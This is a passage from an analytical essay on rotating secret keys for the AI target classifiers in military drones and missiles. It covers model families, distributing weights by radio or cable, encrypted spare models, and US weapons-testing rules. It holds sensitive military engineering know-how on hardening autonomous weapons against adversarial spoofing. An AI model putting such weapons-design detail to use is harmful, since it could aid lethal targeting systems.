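A few dozen families therefore suit a weapon that the enemy rarely recovers intact. They do little to protect small drones that a force loses by the hundred each month, because the enemy would soon hold nearly every key. The enemy would still need an alteration that works on all the families at once, but could optimize it against the real networks instead of imitations based on guesses.

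More families mean more models to test. A computer can run every model on recorded pictures, but nobody can fly 12,000 different classifiers against real targets before deployment. If the owner tests 59 randomly chosen models and all pass, the owner can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of all the models are faulty. In a force of 12,000 drones with a key each, that could still leave 600 faulty ones. With 24 families, the owner can test every model against real targets, which is probably a better reason for using families than the price of training.

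#### Who gets which family

A maker of single-use drones could treat each production batch as a new family. The force would then never have to re-key a drone in the field, because it would soon use up the drones with the old key and the next batch would arrive with a new one. The exposure time would no longer include the time needed to install new keys.

A batch of drones that shares a key tends to go to one place, so the enemy would capture the first of them on the same stretch of front where the rest are flying, and a pattern that fools one would fool the others. If each unit instead receives drones from 24 families with different keys, a truck painted to fool one family would face other families in 23 of 24 attacks, provided that the paint doesn't work across keys. However, mixing lets the enemy collect samples of every family sooner. It still looks better for a weapon that enemies rarely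 recover, and for drones lost in large numbers, a mix of recent batches might combine the advantages of both approaches.

### Getting the weights to the weapons

A radio can send a new key in a fraction of a second. Over an assumed link of one megabit a second, sending the weights of the fully tuned transformer would take 46 minutes, and the link would have to stay up throughout or the transfer would have to resume where it stopped. Sending only secret first and last layers would take 28 seconds. Makers can often store each weight in one byte instead of four, which would cut the 46 minutes to about 12. Rounding the weights changes the network's answers slightly, so the owner has to test the rounded version.

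Families also make key changes faster, because all the units in a family can receive the same broadcast. Sending one file to each of 24 families would take about 18 hours on one channel. If each of the 12,000 drones had a different model, sending them all on that channel would take more than a year.

A cable is much faster, transferring the file in 28 seconds at 100 megabits a second. Most of the work is reaching each weapon. Soldiers can load the file onto a drone that returns to base every day, perhaps while they change its battery.

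#### Munitions in storage

Missiles may spend years in sealed containers, some of which have no outside connector for loading software. Technicians would have to open each of these, load the file, check the missile and reseal the container. For a large stockpile, this could take far longer than the 14 days assumed above.

An enemy who knows a missile's key can't exploit it until the missile is fired, so the owner could store missiles without weights and load the latest model when a unit draws them. Re-keying the stockpile would then require only replacing a file at the depot. In a sudden war, however, the depots would have to load thousands of missiles quickly, and a fault in the loading equipment could leave all of them unusable. For a new design, a connector on the outside of the container looks safer.

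#### Spare models on board

A weapon can carry its future models in encrypted form. Three spare transformers take up about a gigabyte, which is little for a modern memory chip. To re-key, the controller sends only the 32-byte key that decrypts the next model. If that message reaches every unit within a day, the exposure time in the example falls from 17 days to 4.

The captured unit also carries the encrypted spares, so the enemy could unlock them if the controller broadcast the key openly. The controller instead encrypts the key separately for each unit still in friendly hands. Duan and colleagues use this kind of method to deliver their secret values. The device first proves to the sender that it is running approved software in protected hardware, then receives its values over an encrypted channel or in a standard encrypted wrapper. At 40 bytes per message, sending the key to a family of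 500 drones takes 20 kilobytes.

An enemy who captures another unit after the change can still get the unlocked model. The method lets defenders respond faster to each capture but doesn't reduce the number of captures that matter. It also works only for as many changes as there are spares. No published design for a keyed classifier appears to include this method.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), a paper on locking models against unauthorized use, suggests a hierarchy in which a master key controls parts of the working keys, so that the owner has fewer secrets to distribute. A weapon maker could similarly use a one-way function to compute every family's key from one master key. The master key must never leave the owner's protected facility, because anyone who had it could compute all the others. The paper also recommends changing the key after every model update, so that a key the enemy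 already has doesn't open the next version.

#### Units out of contact

Some units, such as a drone team under heavy jamming or a submarine on patrol, will miss a key change. The maker has to decide in advance what a weapon does when its key is out of date.

Duan and colleagues attach a key version number to each model, and the device refuses to load a model whose number is outdated. This is sensible for a server that can fetch a new file. But if weapons stop working when their keys expire, the enemy could jam the radio and disable every weapon that misses the update. If weapons ignore version numbers, someone who briefly gets hold of one could reinstall an old model that the enemy knows how to fool.

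A reasonable compromise would be for the weapon to reject any model older than its current one, but keep using the current one after it expires and warn the operator. The operator could then confirm each target by eye, which would catch some errors but not trucks that the classifier misses.

#### Updates during the war in Ukraine

Drone makers in Ukraine often change their software, mainly to cope with new kinds of jamming, and the short distance between workshop and front helps. This shows that an army can accept frequent updates, but changing a radio setting is a smaller step than replacing the network that recognizes targets. There seems to be no public account of an armed force re-keying a classifier on deployed weapons, and no figure for how long a whole force takes to receive new weights. The 14 days for installation could therefore be far too short or far too long.

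### When a new model needs new tests

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, but not unarmed aircraft or mines. Several of its provisions bear on re-keying:

- The military services must test any changes to a weapon after its initial operational testing, and the Pentagon's testing office oversees the standards for doing so.
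- The services must also watch for changes in the design or the surroundings that call for additional tests.
- Weapons must work as expected against adaptive enemies who take realistic countermeasures.
- Designers must make any AI in the weapon resilient against adversarial attacks and spoofing, and include protection against tampering.

None of these provisions mentions secret keys, but new weights are a change to the system, so a service could hardly argue that a re-keyed classifier needs no test. It could argue for less testing, since the network's architecture, training pictures and task stay the same. Recorded pictures and a few flights might be enough where the original model needed months of trials. The test would have to include attacks made under the old key, because the new key is meant to make those attacks fail.

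#### Senior review

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs this review again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain operator-supervised defensive systems are exempt from the review, but changes to them must still be tested.

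A new key by itself probably doesn't make the algorithm substantially different. The capture that prompted the change might matter more, because an enemy who has studied the weapon may take countermeasures that the reviewers didn't expect. A program office could avoid this dispute by describing re-keying in its first request, with a fixed training method and the scores that each new model must reach. The original approval would then cover any later model that met those conditions. Whether the reviewers would accept such a request is untested.

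#### Changes in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the memorandum to June 5, which made the update due by September 3. There was no public sign of a new version by early October, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. A program that plans its tests around the present wording will likely need to revise them.

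The memorandum also affects who may change a model. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), contracts must prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* also lists materially modifying an AI system as a restricted act, and describes a duty to test systems for security and reliability. A contractor who sent new weights to deployed weapons, or remotely erased their keys after a capture, could easily fall under these terms. The military should therefore give the order to re-key, and the contract should specify what the vendor may do in an emergency.

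A separate Pentagon software instruction took effect on September 8. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that it requires teams using AI tools to write or test software to record the models, versions and important datasets involved. The rule covers programming tools, not the classifier in a weapon. Re-keying would need a similar record linking each unit's serial number to its family, model version and test results, because without it the owner couldn't tell which units a capture had exposed.

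The Pentagon also wants to test autonomous weapons faster. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) describes a September 30 memorandum under which the office in charge of unmanned systems is to try a new way of buying them, with an emphasis on rapid testing and fielding. If the new approach cut the test of a re-keyed model from ten days to two, the exposure time in the example would fall from 28 days to 20, still longer than the 17 days for an owner who has tested the next model in advance.
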